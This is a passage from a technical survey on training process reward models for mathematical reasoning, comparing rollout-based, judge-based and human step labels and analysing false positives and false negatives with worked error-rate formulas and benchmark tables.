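GSM8K answers are whole numbers, so Uesato and colleagues could check them by comparing strings. Harder sets have fractions, intervals and formulas that can be written in several ways, so Zheng and colleagues used a 72-billion-parameter language model to compare them with the reference answers. Under 1% of solutions failed this check even though annotators found no error in them, and most of those came from the two Olympiad-level sets. The fault could lie with the reference answer, the comparison or the annotators. The low figure is reassuring, but it would not count a wrong answer that the checker accepted in a solution with an obvious error. Wrong reference answers do more damage than their frequency suggests,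 because each one spoils the labels of every solution to its problem, and sampling more rollouts does not correct them.

TIPS offers the strongest recent support for using final answers in place of step labels. Fan and colleagues found that outcome accuracy and step accuracy rose together during training, with correlations between 0.78 and 1.00 for three models. Almost any two quantities that improve during training will correlate, so a second result is more informative. A judge that had to answer without writing out its reasoning lost 5.6 points of outcome accuracy during training, while the version that wrote out its reasoning gained 17.6. Guessing the outcome without written reasoning was apparently too hard, so a judge had to check something to improve.

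Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct is a counterexample, since its step checking got worse. But a version of it trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning got better at both checking steps and predicting outcomes, and kept those gains. So whether checking is the easier skill to learn depends on what the model already does. Fan and colleagues suggest stopping training when outcome accuracy levels off and responses start getting shorter, which requires no step labels.

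The evidence from ordinary ORMs, which write no reasoning, is weaker than it was in 2022. Zhang and colleagues fed a 72-billion-parameter ORM each ProcessBench solution one step at a time and got an average F1 of 38.9. That beats several open PRMs, including the ones trained on Math-Shepherd labels, but is 17.6 points below a PRM a tenth of the size trained on human labels. The ORM also reported errors in more than half of the GSM8K solutions that had none.

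### The error rates of hard labels

The premise about the completer lends itself to arithmetic. Let p be the probability that one rollout from a sound prefix reaches the right answer, and q the same probability for a flawed prefix. Assume that the K rollouts are independent and that the checker makes no mistakes. A hard label is 0 only if all K rollouts fail, so

false-negative rate = (1 − p)^K

false-positive rate = 1 − (1 − q)^K

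Here is a hard problem, on which the completer succeeds from a sound prefix one time in 20 and from a flawed one time in 50:

| Rollouts (K) | False negatives (p = 0.05) | False positives (q = 0.02) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.95 | 0.02 |
| 8 | 0.66 | 0.15 |
| 16 | 0.44 | 0.28 |
| 32 | 0.19 | 0.48 |
| 64 | 0.04 | 0.73 |

With eight rollouts, two thirds of the sound prefixes get the label 0. With 64, nearly three quarters of the flawed ones get the label 1. The sum of the two rates is smallest at

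K = ln[ ln(1 − q) / ln(1 − p) ] / ln[ (1 − p) / (1 − q) ]

which is about 30 here. The rates are then 0.21 and 0.45, so if sound and flawed prefixes are equally common, a third of the labels are wrong at the best possible setting.

On an easy problem with p = 0.8 and the same q, three rollouts work best, giving a false-negative rate of 0.008 and a false-positive rate of 0.06. More rollouts mostly add false positives. This fits Wang and colleagues' check of GSM8K labels, where hard labels got worse after four rollouts.

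A checker that accepts some wrong answers has the same effect as a larger q. If it accepts one wrong answer in 200, a prefix whose rollouts all end in wrong answers still has a 4% chance of a positive label with eight rollouts and a 27% chance with 64.

Requiring more than one success reduces false positives but increases false negatives. On the hard problem, requiring two successes in eight cuts the false positives to 1% and raises the false negatives to 94%. Zhang and colleagues tested stricter thresholds on 3 million training solutions with eight rollouts per step. As they raised the required share of successes from one eighth to seven eighths, their PRMs got worse on both best-of-8 and ProcessBench, which suggests that false negatives did more harm than false positives on their data.

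Soft labels avoid the all-or-nothing rule, but distinguishing 0.05 from 0.02 with a 5% error rate on each side takes nearly 400 rollouts per step. Even then, someone has to know that the threshold for this problem is near 0.035. On an easier problem a flawed prefix may have a value of 0.3, so no single threshold suits both, and more rollouts cannot help because the values of sound and flawed prefixes overlap across problems. *The Critical Horizon* states the general principle: without step labels, any test of a step's validity has to rely on a difference between the outcomes that follow valid and invalid steps. If p equals q, no such difference exists. In the running example, the difference has the wrong sign for a policy that often drops the minus sign, because that policy is more likely to reach the correct answer from the flawed prefix after step 6 than from the sound prefix after step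 3.

Few direct measurements of p exist. Li and Li reported figures above 0.5, but these came from a 70-billion-parameter completer, and an average above 0.5 can still include many hard problems where p is lower.

### Rollouts, a model judge and people

Zhang and colleagues' comparison of label sources shows how far the premises hold as problems get harder. All four PRMs below started from the same 7-billion-parameter model, and the scores are F1 on ProcessBench.

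| Source of step labels | Training samples | GSM8K | MATH | OlympiadBench | Omni-MATH |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rollouts (Math-Shepherd dataset) | 440,000 | 62.5 | 31.6 | 13.7 | 7.7 |
| Rollouts (Qwen team's data) | 860,000 | 74.0 | 47.3 | 19.4 | 19.8 |
| Model judge (Qwen team's data) | 860,000 | 60.9 | 49.5 | 39.4 | 36.1 |
| Human annotators (PRM800K) | 264,000 | 68.2 | 62.6 | 50.7 | 44.3 |

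On grade-school problems, the Qwen team's rollout labels beat even the human ones, 74.0 to 68.2. On Omni-MATH they lost by 19.8 to 44.3.

The human-label PRM's deficit on GSM8K may come partly from its training data, since PRM800K contains only MATH problems and no grade-school ones. The GSM8K part of the benchmark is also small, with 207 flawed solutions and 193 sound ones. On the hard sets, the difference in training data strengthens the case for human labels, because the human-label PRM had under a third as many samples as the other PRM and had to generalise from MATH to harder problems.

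The PRM trained on rollout labels scored 13 points higher on GSM8K than the PRM trained on the model judge's labels for the same solutions, but 16 points lower on Omni-MATH. The judge, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, averages 61.2 when tested directly on the benchmark, while the PRM trained on its labels averages 46.5. Much of the judge's accuracy is lost in training the PRM, so these PRM scores are only a rough guide to the quality of the labels.

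F1 combines the share of sound solutions a PRM accepts with the share of errors it locates. The PRM trained on the Qwen team's rollouts accepted 91.2% of the sound solutions on GSM8K, but only 41.3% on OlympiadBench and 54.4% on Omni-MATH. The judge-trained PRM accepted at least 94.8% on every set. The rollout PRM's drop on hard problems would be expected if completers often failed to reach the correct answer from sound prefixes. It also located only 12.1% of the errors on Omni-MATH, against 22.3% for the judge-trained PRM, so it had both of the problems in the table of error rates.

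The evidence about completers is indirect, however, and one row does not fit. The PRM trained on the Math-Shepherd dataset accepted almost all the sound Omni-MATH solutions and missed almost all the errors, although its labels came from a much weaker completer. Its training problems came only from GSM8K and MATH, and it seems to have learned to accept nearly everything unlike its training data.

Zhang and colleagues attribute the improvement from the first row to the second to the larger dataset, but the completer was also better. More data of the same kind may not help much. In an earlier trial, they sampled six to eight solutions for each of about 500,000 problems, or at least 3 million in total. The PRM trained on the rollout labels averaged 40.2, against 40.1 for the PRM in the table. *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* likewise concludes from its ProcessBench results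 that step annotations remain particularly important for finding errors. Its RSP model, which used both kinds of label, beat the Qwen team's more heavily supervised PRM by 4.2 points on MATH but did not beat it overall.

### A theorem about outcome data

However, Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025) prove in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* that, under a condition on the data, reinforcement learning from outcomes is statistically about as easy as reinforcement learning from step rewards. This seems to suggest that final answers can sometimes stand in for step labels.

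In their setting, a fixed policy has produced n solutions of H steps each. Every step has a true reward, but the learner sees only the total for each solution. It picks the step-reward function whose totals fit the observed ones best, by least squares. Write J(π) for the true expected total of a policy π and Ĵ(π) for the expected total according to the fitted rewards. With probability at least 1 − δ, every policy π satisfies

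|Ĵ(π) − J(π)| ≤ constant · H^(3/2) · √( C · log(|R|/δ) / n )

where |R| is the number of reward functions the learner chooses from and C measures how well the data cover π. To bring the error below ε, the learner therefore needs a number of solutions proportional to H³ · C / ε². Standard methods that see every step reward also need a number proportional to C / ε², so the price of seeing only totals is a power of H. That price can still be steep, since H³ is 1,000 for a ten-step solution, but the bound is a worst case and may be loose.

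Surprisingly, the data need to cover only the individual steps π takes, not its whole sequences. C is the largest ratio between how often π takes some step in some situation and how often the data contain that step in that situation. Suppose there are ten steps with two options each, where the options in the data were chosen at random, π always takes the first option, and both options lead to the same next situation. Each of π's choices is twice as common under π as in the data, so C is 2, while the whole sequence of ten is 1,024 times as common. Earlier analyses of outcome data depended on the larger number.

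The proof has to rule out errors that cancel, such as a fitted reward that is too high at one step and too low at another. When many solutions pass through the same situation and then diverge, such errors would make the fitted totals vary in ways that don't match the data. The only errors that can remain are nearly constant at each well-visited situation, and those add little error to the expected total of a new policy.

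This setup describes language models poorly. Their "situation" is the prefix, and two different prefixes never merge, so C in the example would also be 1,024. Jia, Rakhlin and Xie acknowledge this when they discuss language models that work token by token. The theorem still holds there, but it loses most of its advantage over the older bounds.

The theorem also concerns how much data is needed, not whether the reasoning is sound. It guarantees that the learner can estimate a policy's expected total reward. If that total is the outcome label, the running example earns the full reward, and a policy that produces only spurious solutions is optimal. The theorem doesn't guarantee that the learner can recover step labels either, because a function that gives the last step the outcome label and every other step zero fits the totals perfectly without locating any error. If the true step rewards marked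 each step's correctness, their total would give the number of flawed steps, which checking a final answer can't provide. The paper itself lists catching mistakes on the way to a right answer as one advantage of step rewards.

*The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) compares step labels with outcome labels in a related setting, where a learner sees one or the other and has to produce a verifier that tells whether a chain of reasoning reaches the right answer. There, too, step labels are used to predict outcomes with fewer examples, not to check that the reasoning is correct.

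Outcome labels are not always statistically equivalent to step labels when a learner gathers its own data. *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Jia and colleagues, 2025) finds that with good coverage, learning from outcomes again takes only about H times as many attempts, where H is the number of steps. But it constructs two-step problems with d unknown parameters in which a learner needs on the order of d² attempts with step rewards and exponentially many in d with outcome rewards. The paper also shows that fitting a reward model first and then exploring with it can fail completely in the worst case, because the learner may never visit the places where the model is wrong.

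A second result from Jia, Rakhlin and Xie applies directly to rollout labels. If a developer rewards each step with its value under some completer and trains a policy to maximise the sum, the policy can end up at least 1/3 short of the best achievable total, on a scale from 0 to 1. Suppose one approach to a problem has a value of 0.6 after each of its two steps, and nothing can improve on that. Another has a value of only 0.1 after its first step, but a good second step makes success certain. The values add up to 1.2 for the first approach and 1.1 for the second, so training favours the first even though the second can always succeed.

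Rewarding the change in value instead of the value itself removes the problem. If the completer's starting value is 0.6, the changes add up to 0 for the first approach and to −0.5 + 0.9 = 0.4 for the second. The intermediate values cancel, leaving the final chance of success minus a constant. The paper proves that this reward, called the advantage, leaves the best policy unchanged whichever completer supplies it, where "best" again means best at reaching right answers.

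### Formal proof

Uesato and colleagues' rule of thumb is that outcome feedback suits tasks with a "reliable and complete" measure of success. Final answers in mathematics are fairly reliable but far from complete. Formal proofs come much closer to being both. In a proof assistant such as Lean, the author writes the theorem and its proof in a precise language, and a small program called the kernel checks every inference and accepts the proof only if all of them are valid. The result is then the product of the step marks, as in the tasks that *The Critical Horizon* describes.

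In the running example, a formal proof that 5 is the only solution would have to derive x² − 8x + 5 = 2x from x² − 8x + 16 = 11 − 2x, and the checker would reject that line whatever came after it. If a prefix contains an invalid inference and has to stay in the finished proof, q is zero, so the false-positive rate is zero for every K. A developer can therefore safely copy the positive label of an accepted proof onto all of its steps, which is unsafe when only the final answer has been checked.

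A completer can still produce false negatives. It may fail all 64 times from a valid partial proof, and the formula (1 − p)^K still gives the probability of this. These false negatives hardly matter for judging whether steps are valid, because the checker can test each step directly and developers don't need to infer validity from rollouts. But valid steps can still lead to a dead end. For example, a proof may reduce its goal to a stronger claim that is false, and the checker will accept every step up to that point. A PRM that guides proof search therefore still has to estimate the chance of completing the proof from each step, and rollouts remain a sensible way to train it.

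The remaining weak point is the theorem statement. If someone mistranslates the problem, for example by asking only for a proof that 5 solves the equation, the checker will accept a proof that never addresses the other candidates, and every step label will be correct for the mistranslated problem rather than the original.

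## False positives: flawed steps that pass as correct

A final-answer check, unlike a proof checker, accepts an invalid step whenever the answer is still correct. This happens when errors cancel, when the policy guesses the answer or has memorized it, and when a completer corrects the mistake. The checking program can also accept a wrong answer. Most published remedies address only one of these causes.

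### Cancelled errors, repaired errors and lenient checkers

Errors that cancel out can make both outcome labels and rollout labels wrong. In the running example, the wrong factorisation at step 6 cancels the effect of the lost minus sign, so the solution gets an outcome label of 1. Most rollouts from step 6 in the earlier table also succeed without correcting either error.

When a completer repairs an earlier mistake, it distorts only the labels estimated from rollouts. In the rollout that happened to restore the sign after step 4, every later step may be correct, but the rollout's success still counts as evidence for step 4, which contained the error.

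Mang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards*, sorted the flaws in right-answer solutions by a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model that they had trained on final answers. Their annotators counted 131:

| Flaw | Example | Count |
|---|---|---|
| Unchecked conditions | divides by x without ruling out x = 0 | 34 |
| Numerical coincidence | "cancels" the sixes in 16/64 and gets 1/4 | 22 |
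| Generalising from a few cases | tests n = 1, 2, 3 and declares a rule | 21 |
| Miracle step | writes x = 1003 after a muddle, with no derivation | 21 |
| Unproved assumption | takes a triangle to be equilateral, which happens to be the best case | 18 |
| Error that does not matter | finds x = −5 instead of 5 when the question asks for \|x\| | 15 |

Luck is a poor explanation for many of the miracle steps. Mang and colleagues made the model answer without writing any reasoning and collected its 64 most probable answers. These included the right answer for 83% of the problems with miracle steps and 63% of those with other flaws. Blind guessing would do far worse, because many of the answers are formulas or could be any number from 0 to 999. The researchers suspect that the model remembers some answers from its training data.

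During rollouts, a completer that has memorized the answer can reach it from any prefix, sound or flawed. Using a completer that has already seen the training questions, as the Math-Shepherd paper recommends, could therefore add false positives.

The answer checker adds errors of its own. Llama's original attempt ends with "5 and 1", which is wrong, but a program that reads only the first number would accept it. The *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* (2025) compares four rule-based checkers on the same rollouts and warns that Math-Verify, the one the Skywork developers adopted, can still return wrong verdicts on unusual formatting and on problems with several answers. Parsing can also alter the reference answer, so they compare the answers as plain text before falling back on Math-Verify's comparison.

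### Whether stronger completers repair more

A stronger completer could repair errors more often. If each rollout from step 4 has a one-in-eight chance of restoring the sign, eight rollouts give that step a hard label of 1 about 66% of the time. If each rollout had a one-in-two chance, the step would get that label 99.6% of the time.

*Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* has the most relevant measurements. It compares hard labels from several completers with the human labels in PRM800K. It then has a 7-billion-parameter judge read the successful rollouts and discount any that explicitly correct the step under test. The table gives the percentage of labels that agree with the human ones for the five instruction-tuned completers.

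| Completer | Hard labels | Repaired rollouts discounted | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 66.5 | 69.1 | 2.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 66.5 | 69.3 | 2.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 61.0 | 68.2 | 7.2 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 61.0 | 67.8 | 6.8 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 63.1 | 66.7 | 3.6 |

The completer's size makes little difference to the agreement of the raw labels. But agreement counts both kinds of error, so a larger completer could produce more false positives and fewer false negatives with the same total.

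The last column is more informative. Discounting rollouts can only change a label from 1 to 0, so the gain measures how many false positives the judge removed, minus the sound steps it wrongly marked down. Among the three general-purpose models, the gain shrinks with size, whereas it should grow if stronger completers produced more false positives by repairing errors. The gain also falls with a 14-billion-parameter judge, from 10.0 points to 4.1, which makes it less likely that the decline occurs only because a small judge misses the subtler repairs of a 32-billion-parameter model.

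These figures don't support the worry about stronger completers, though it is reasonable in theory. They cover only completers from the Qwen2.5 generation of 2024. Newer reasoning models would be a much harder test because they routinely reread and revise their own work.

### How common spurious solutions are

The share of spurious solutions in ProcessBench rises with difficulty. The benchmark's balanced selection of solutions doesn't explain this, because Zhang and colleagues found the same rise when they picked right-answer solutions at random from eight attempts per problem.

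Drawing more samples does not eliminate false positives. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Examining False Positives under Inference Scaling for Mathematical Reasoning*, had people check solutions that reward models had selected from up to 256 candidates. Accuracy rose with the number of candidates, but a gap remained between the share of solutions with right answers and the share with sound reasoning. On AIME, a difficult American math competition, the small math-specialized model Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B-Instruct had a lower share of false positives than the general-purpose Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. In one case, the Llama model described a calculation in seven headed steps, carried out none of it, and gave the right answer, 245.

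The gap matters even more for pass@N, which counts a problem as solved if any of N attempts has the right answer. Wang, Yang and colleagues found a much higher share of spurious solutions under pass@N than under best-of-N. Mang and colleagues gave their outcome-trained model 1,024 attempts at each AIME 2024 problem. It produced a sound solution for 26.7% of the problems, and the share with a right answer was 31.2 percentage points higher.

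Reasoning models also produce false positives. For *Right Is Not Enough*, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) collected solutions by DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B to 146 competition problems with checkable answers. Mathematics graduate students with competition experience reviewed each solution in three rounds.

| Source of problems | Problems | Right answers | Right answers with sound reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
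| China Mathematical Olympiad, preliminary contest | 59 | 52 | 53.8% |
| International Mathematical Olympiad | 31 | 13 | 0% |
| OpenMathReasoning dataset | 56 | 52 | 57.7% |
| All | 146 | 117 | 49.6% |

The paper's introduction gives 57.7% as the share of OpenMathReasoning solutions that are flawed, but the counts in its table only add up if that is the share that are sound. The standard was strict, requiring every step to follow from the ones before it. Logical fallacies were the main error in 59.8% of the flawed solutions, and guessing was the main error in 34.1%. On an Olympiad problem, guessing can mean finding the right function without proving that it is the only one, and a final-answer check cannot detect the missing proof.

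Deciding how strictly to judge steps is difficult. Wang, Yang and colleagues let annotators ignore minor errors that do not affect the answer, yet one of their examples of a spurious solution contains such an error. The model gave ∛4 + ∛2 + 1 as about 3.318 instead of about 3.847, but the problem needed only the whole-number part, 3.

*When Small Models Are Right for Wrong Reasons* (2026) reports the highest figures, with flawed reasoning behind 50% to 69% of correct answers from three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. I would give these figures little weight because they depend on a reasoning-integrity score with a cut-off of 0.8, and because the GSM8K figure of 55.4% is about sixteen times the 3.5% that ProcessBench's annotators found. Differences between models could hardly explain a gap that large.

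Stronger models seem to produce fewer spurious solutions to the same problems, but they still produce some. Mang and colleagues took 32 questions on which their 4-billion-parameter model had reached the right answer only through flawed reasoning, and gave them to leading models of 2025. The reasoning was flawed in 4 of 29 correct answers from GPT-5-thinking, 8 of 27 from Gemini 2.5 Pro, 11 of 26 from Claude 4 Sonnet and 12 of 25 from o4-mini. Because the questions were chosen for this failure, the rates are a poor guide to ordinary use.

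### What spurious solutions cost a reward model

*Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023) found a way to separate the harm done by spurious solutions from the benefit of knowing where an error is. The OpenAI team first trained a large PRM from GPT-4 on about 800,000 human labels covering 75,000 solutions, which became PRM800K. Choosing among 1,860 solutions per problem, the PRM got 78.2% of MATH500 right and clearly beat an ORM. But the ORM had been trained on a different and much larger set of solutions, so the result couldn't show why the PRM was better.

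For a fairer comparison, they trained small reward models on identical solutions and changed only the labels. The large PRM stood in for human annotators, who would have cost too much. If it noticed the lost minus sign, the running example would have received these labels:

| Source of labels | Labels for the running example |
|---|---|
| Check of the final answer | right |
| Large PRM, one verdict per solution | wrong |
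| Large PRM, step by step | steps 1 to 3 right, step 4 wrong, no labels after that |

The final-answer check and the large PRM's overall verdict each give one label per solution. They differ mainly on spurious solutions, which reach the correct answer through flawed steps, so the performance gap between the reward models trained on these two kinds of label measures how much spurious solutions hurt training. The large PRM's step labels agree with its overall verdict on which solutions are flawed, but they also show where the error is. The gap between the reward models trained on the step labels and on the overall verdict therefore measures how much locating the error helps.

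Both gaps were clear when the reward models chose among 500 solutions. For every amount of training data, the reward model trained on the large PRM's verdicts did better than the one trained on final-answer checks, and the one trained on the PRM's step labels did better still. Final-answer supervision therefore accepts spurious solutions and also provides no labels for individual steps. Removing every spurious solution from the training data would fix only the first problem.

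The experiment probably understates the harm from spurious solutions. It graded the chosen solutions by their final answers, so a reward model that picked the running example was still counted as correct. The large PRM also made mistakes, and in one published example it rated as correct a probability solution that counted five favourable outcomes where there are ten. Lightman and colleagues had noticed that it was biased towards rating steps as correct, so they treated a step as wrong whenever the PRM gave it more than a 20% probability of being wrong.

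Lightman and colleagues considered the large PRM's verdicts the more relevant baseline because, in their view, MATH arguably exaggerates the problem of spurious solutions compared with other fields. Within mathematics, however, the ProcessBench rates are much higher on the Olympiad-level sets than on MATH, which suggests that MATH understates the problem relative to harder mathematics.

### Which PRMs notice

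ProcessBench contains 521 flawed solutions with right answers. Zhang and colleagues measured how often PRMs located the first error in each. A PRM trained on the Math-Shepherd dataset located 3.8% on average over the benchmark's four sets, and one trained on human labels located 38.2%. The table compares the percentage of first errors located in these solutions with the percentage in all flawed solutions, which shows how much harder the first error is to locate when the final answer is right.

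| Training labels | MATH, all flawed | MATH, right answer | Omni-MATH, all flawed | Omni-MATH, right answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rollouts (Math-Shepherd dataset) | 18.9 | 9.6 | 4.0 | 1.2 |
| Human annotators (PRM800K) | 48.0 | 50.0 | 29.8 | 28.2 |
| Rollouts confirmed by a judge, 7B PRM | 68.0 | 68.1 | 55.2 | 56.0 |
| Rollouts confirmed by a judge, 72B PRM | 74.2 | 76.6 | 64.8 | 64.5 |

A right final answer has almost no effect on the detection rate with human labels, but cuts it by half or more with Math-Shepherd's labels. The actual difference between right-answer and wrong-answer cases is larger, because the "all flawed" columns include the right-answer cases.

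PRM800K contains few spurious solutions, which reach the right answer through flawed steps. Lightman and colleagues mostly showed their annotators convincing solutions with wrong answers, and only 14.2% of the solutions in the dataset ended correctly. A PRM apparently doesn't need many spurious examples to learn to catch them, as long as its labels are based on whether each step is correct.

The two PRMs in the last rows averaged 53.9% and 58.1% over the four sets. These averages weight GSM8K, which has only seven such cases, the same as Omni-MATH, which has 259. If every case is weighted equally, the averages are about 4% for the Math-Shepherd labels, 33% for the human labels, and 56% and 66% for the judge-confirmed labels.

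### Keeping only the labels that two methods agree on

Those last two PRMs were trained on data that passed the filter described earlier, which drops a solution when rollouts and a model judge disagree about the error. In a trial, 40% of solutions passed the filter. A PRM trained on them was far better at finding errors than one trained on all the rollout labels, and about as good as one trained on all the judge's labels. The released versions were trained on about 1.5 million filtered samples. The 7-billion-parameter version reached an average F1 of 73.5 on ProcessBench, 17 points above the PRM trained on human labels. Unlike the PRMs trained on unfiltered data, it also beat majority voting in best-of-8, by 1.4 points.

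Before filtering, PRMs trained on soft and hard labels performed about equally well, but after filtering, hard labels were clearly better. Zhang and colleagues suggest that noise had hidden the difference, and that giving correct steps soft labels below 1 makes them harder to distinguish from incorrect ones.

The filter avoids bad labels by discarding solutions when the rollouts and the judge disagree about the first error. In the running example, the rollouts in the earlier table first fail completely after step 5, while a good judge would name step 4, so the filter discards the solution. The filter therefore tends to remove solutions with repairable errors and keep those whose errors the completer never overcame. This leaves the PRM with fewer training examples in which a repairable error is labeled as an error.

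The two methods can also agree on a wrong label. If the completer corrects the lost sign when continuing from every prefix and the judge misses the error, both methods accept the solution, and it enters the training data with seven positive labels. The judge, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, locates only 36.6% of the first errors in ProcessBench's Omni-MATH solutions, so it must miss many errors on problems of that difficulty.

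### Discounting repairs and revising labels

The noise-aware method of January 2026 tries to correct labels instead of discarding solutions. First, a judge checks each rollout that reaches the right answer and counts it as a failure for the step under test if a later step explicitly revises that step. Suppose the one successful rollout after step 4 explicitly corrects that step's sign error. The count then falls from one success in eight to none, and the hard label correctly becomes 0.

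Training then proceeds in rounds. A PRM learns from the filtered labels and scores every step in its own training data. Where its score differs from the label by more than a threshold, the score replaces the label, and a new PRM trains on the revised set. The threshold falls from 0.3 to 0.2 to 0.1 over three rounds.

With 128,000 solutions and a 7-billion-parameter PRM, the average F1 on ProcessBench rose from 30.4 with raw rollout labels to 44.3 with the repair filter and 57.4 after the rounds of revision. The final score is close to the result for human labels, and the method needed no human step labels for training.

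One test case asks for the sum of the smallest and largest prime factors of 10101. The solution factors 10101 into 3 × 7 × 481 and treats 481 as prime, although it is 13 × 37. The PRM trained on raw labels gave this step 88.9 out of 100. The score fell to 42.6 with the repair filter and to 35.8 with the revisions.

The repair filter doesn't catch errors that cancel. In the running example, the rollouts after step 6 contain no repair for the judge to find. The filter might also miss a repair if the completer writes the correct sign without mentioning the error. Revising the labels could still catch such flawed steps if the PRM has learned from other solutions that they are wrong.

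However, revision relies on the PRM being right when its prediction differs from a label. *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* argues that this is likely once the filter has removed most of the noise. But in the paper's own check, about three in ten labels still differed from the human ones after filtering. Revision would also never correct an error that the PRM makes consistently, because the PRM would confirm it in every round. The pseudo-label PRM described earlier shows how badly revision can fail when it starts too early.

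### PRISM and the ceiling on best-of-N

PRMs trained on cleaner labels still accept many flawed steps. In *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models*, Agrawal, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) used PRMBench, a benchmark that grades verdicts on individual steps, to test the 7-billion-parameter PRM trained on judge-confirmed labels. It accepted 69.3% of the wrong steps and rejected only 4.3% of the correct ones. They attribute this to imbalanced training data, since 73.1% of the steps in PRM800K are correct and a PRM trained with cross-entropy learns to favour approval. This PRM was trained on other data, so the explanation is plausible but untested in its case.

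Their case for concentrating on false positives is a theorem about best-of-N. It assumes a reward model that simply accepts or rejects each solution, with the final choice falling on one of the accepted solutions. Let p be the share of the policy's solutions that are good, α the chance that the reward model accepts a bad one, and β the chance that it rejects a good one. If β is 0 and N is large, the chance of choosing a good solution approaches

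ceiling = p / (p + (1 − p)α)

If 300 of 1,000 solutions are good and α, the share of bad solutions that the reward model accepts, is 0.2, the model accepts all 300 good solutions and 140 of the 700 bad ones. A solution picked at random from those accepted is then good 68% of the time (300 of 440). Sampling more solutions cannot raise this figure, because it adds good and bad ones in the same proportion. Cutting α to 0.05 raises it to 90%.

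The theorem's other half sets α to 0. Every accepted solution is then good, and the chance of success approaches 1 however many good ones the reward model rejects, provided it accepts some. From this, Agrawal and colleagues conclude that false negatives merely slow convergence. But this conclusion holds only when there are no false positives at all. With both kinds of error, the formula in their own proof gives

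ceiling = p(1 − β) / ( p(1 − β) + (1 − p)α )

If the reward model in the example also rejects half the good solutions, it accepts 150 good ones and 140 bad ones, and the ceiling drops from 68% to 52%. Here are the ceilings for p = 0.3:

| False-positive rate α | β = 0 | β = 0.5 | β = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 0.05 | 90% | 81% | 46% |
| 0.2 | 68% | 52% | 18% |
| 0.5 | 46% | 30% | 8% |

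For a given p, the ceiling depends only on the ratio α/(1 − β). Accepting half as many good solutions lowers the ceiling as much as accepting twice as many bad ones. At α = 0.2 and β = 0.9, the reward model does worse than a random pick, which would succeed 30% of the time.

Actual PRMs give graded scores, and best-of-N selects the solution with the highest one. As N grows, the choice depends increasingly on a few extreme scores, so accuracy can level off or, in a case the theorem doesn't cover, fall. Lightman and colleagues saw a slight fall with their ORM on the easiest MATH problems, because a larger pool was more likely to include a wrong solution with a very high score.

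PRISM, the training method in the same paper, replaces the cross-entropy loss with a comparison. It takes a good and a bad next step for the same prefix, with scores r⁺ and r⁻, and minimises

loss = −log σ(r⁺ − r⁻)

where σ is the sigmoid function. The loss falls as the good step pulls ahead of the bad one, whatever their absolute scores. PRM800K supplied about 26,000 such pairs. To get more, Agrawal and colleagues used later steps from the same solution as bad next steps. In the equation example, "x² − 8x + 16 = 11 − 2x" would count as a bad continuation of the bare problem, because it skips the steps that lead there. This brought the total to about 220,000 pairs, and training moved from easy pairs to hard ones.

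On PRMBench, PRISM cut the false-positive rate from 69.3% to 47.1% but raised the false-negative rate from 4.3% to 12.7%. Both changes affect the ceiling. Suppose that 30% of solutions are sound, that each flawed one has a single wrong step, and that the PRM judges steps independently and accepts a solution only if it accepts every step. The ratio α/(1 − β) is then the same for solutions as for steps, and the ceiling rises from 37% to 44%. Without the extra false negatives, the ceiling would have reached 47%, so they removed about a quarter of the possible gain.

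Agrawal and colleagues report that PRISM improves results in best-of-N and in step-by-step search guided by a PRM. Its results on ProcessBench are less favourable. On the OlympiadBench subset, the PRM located more of the errors (58.5%, up from 54.6%) but accepted fewer of the sound solutions (72.6%, down from 85.5%), and F1 fell from 66.7 to 64.8. The added pairs may be part of the reason, because they train the PRM to penalise a valid step that arrives early, and strong solvers often skip steps. PRISM also builds its pairs from human step labels, so it cannot correct labels that come from final answers.

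## False negatives: sound steps marked as errors

PRISM's choice of training pairs added false negatives. In most O-PRMs, false negatives come from the labels, because a rollout can fail for reasons unrelated to the step it starts from.

### Four ways to condemn a sound step

Llama's attempt to solve x = √(11 − 2x) + 4 has three sound steps before it drops the minus sign. Any of four faults can cause those steps to be labeled 0, which marks them as errors.

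| Fault | What happens to steps 1 to 3 | Do more rollouts help? |
|---|---|---|
| A later mistake | The attempt ends in "5 and 1", and ORM training copies its 0 onto every step | Yes, they replace the copied label |
| Too few rollouts | The completer succeeds one time in ten, and all eight rollouts fail (a 43% chance) | Yes |
| A completer too weak for the problem | The completer never tests for false roots, so every rollout fails | No |
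| A strict answer checker | Rollouts end in "x ∈ {5}", the reference answer is "5", and the checker rejects them all | No |

The weak completer can do the algebra correctly and still give the wrong answer. From x² − 8x + 16 = 11 − 2x it gets x² − 6x + 5 = 0, factorises and answers "5 and 1". Squaring both sides at step 2 introduced the false root 1, and the completer never checks its solutions in the original equation. All three sound prefixes therefore have a value of 0, whether the developer samples eight rollouts or 8,000. A search for the first error would mark step 1 as the error, although that step only subtracts 4 from both sides.

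If the completer tested its roots one time in ten, the problem would be too few rollouts, and running 32 would reduce the chance of a false negative to about 3%. A developer who sees eight failed rollouts cannot tell these two cases apart.

The measurements in *SCAN* suggest that weak completers are a major source of false negatives. Four open models labelled the ProcessBench solutions with eight rollouts per step, and also tried each problem 16 times from scratch. Labels that put the first error too early came mainly from problems the completer usually failed. For the stronger Qwen completer, labels that put the error too late were concentrated on problems it usually solved. The same completer can therefore produce false negatives on hard problems and false positives on easy ones.

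### GLoRe and the pessimistic ORM

In *GLoRe*, Havrilla, Raparthy and colleagues (2024) studied false negatives while training Llama 2 models to correct their own solutions. They wanted to use an ORM to decide which drafts needed correcting and to locate the first error, which they took to be the first step with a score of 0.5 or less. The ORM often flagged valid steps as errors.

Havrilla and colleagues argue that an ORM scoring a partial solution acts as the value function of the policy that produced its training data. If that policy nearly always fails at division, the ORM gives a division problem a low score before the policy has written anything. They call such an ORM overly pessimistic.

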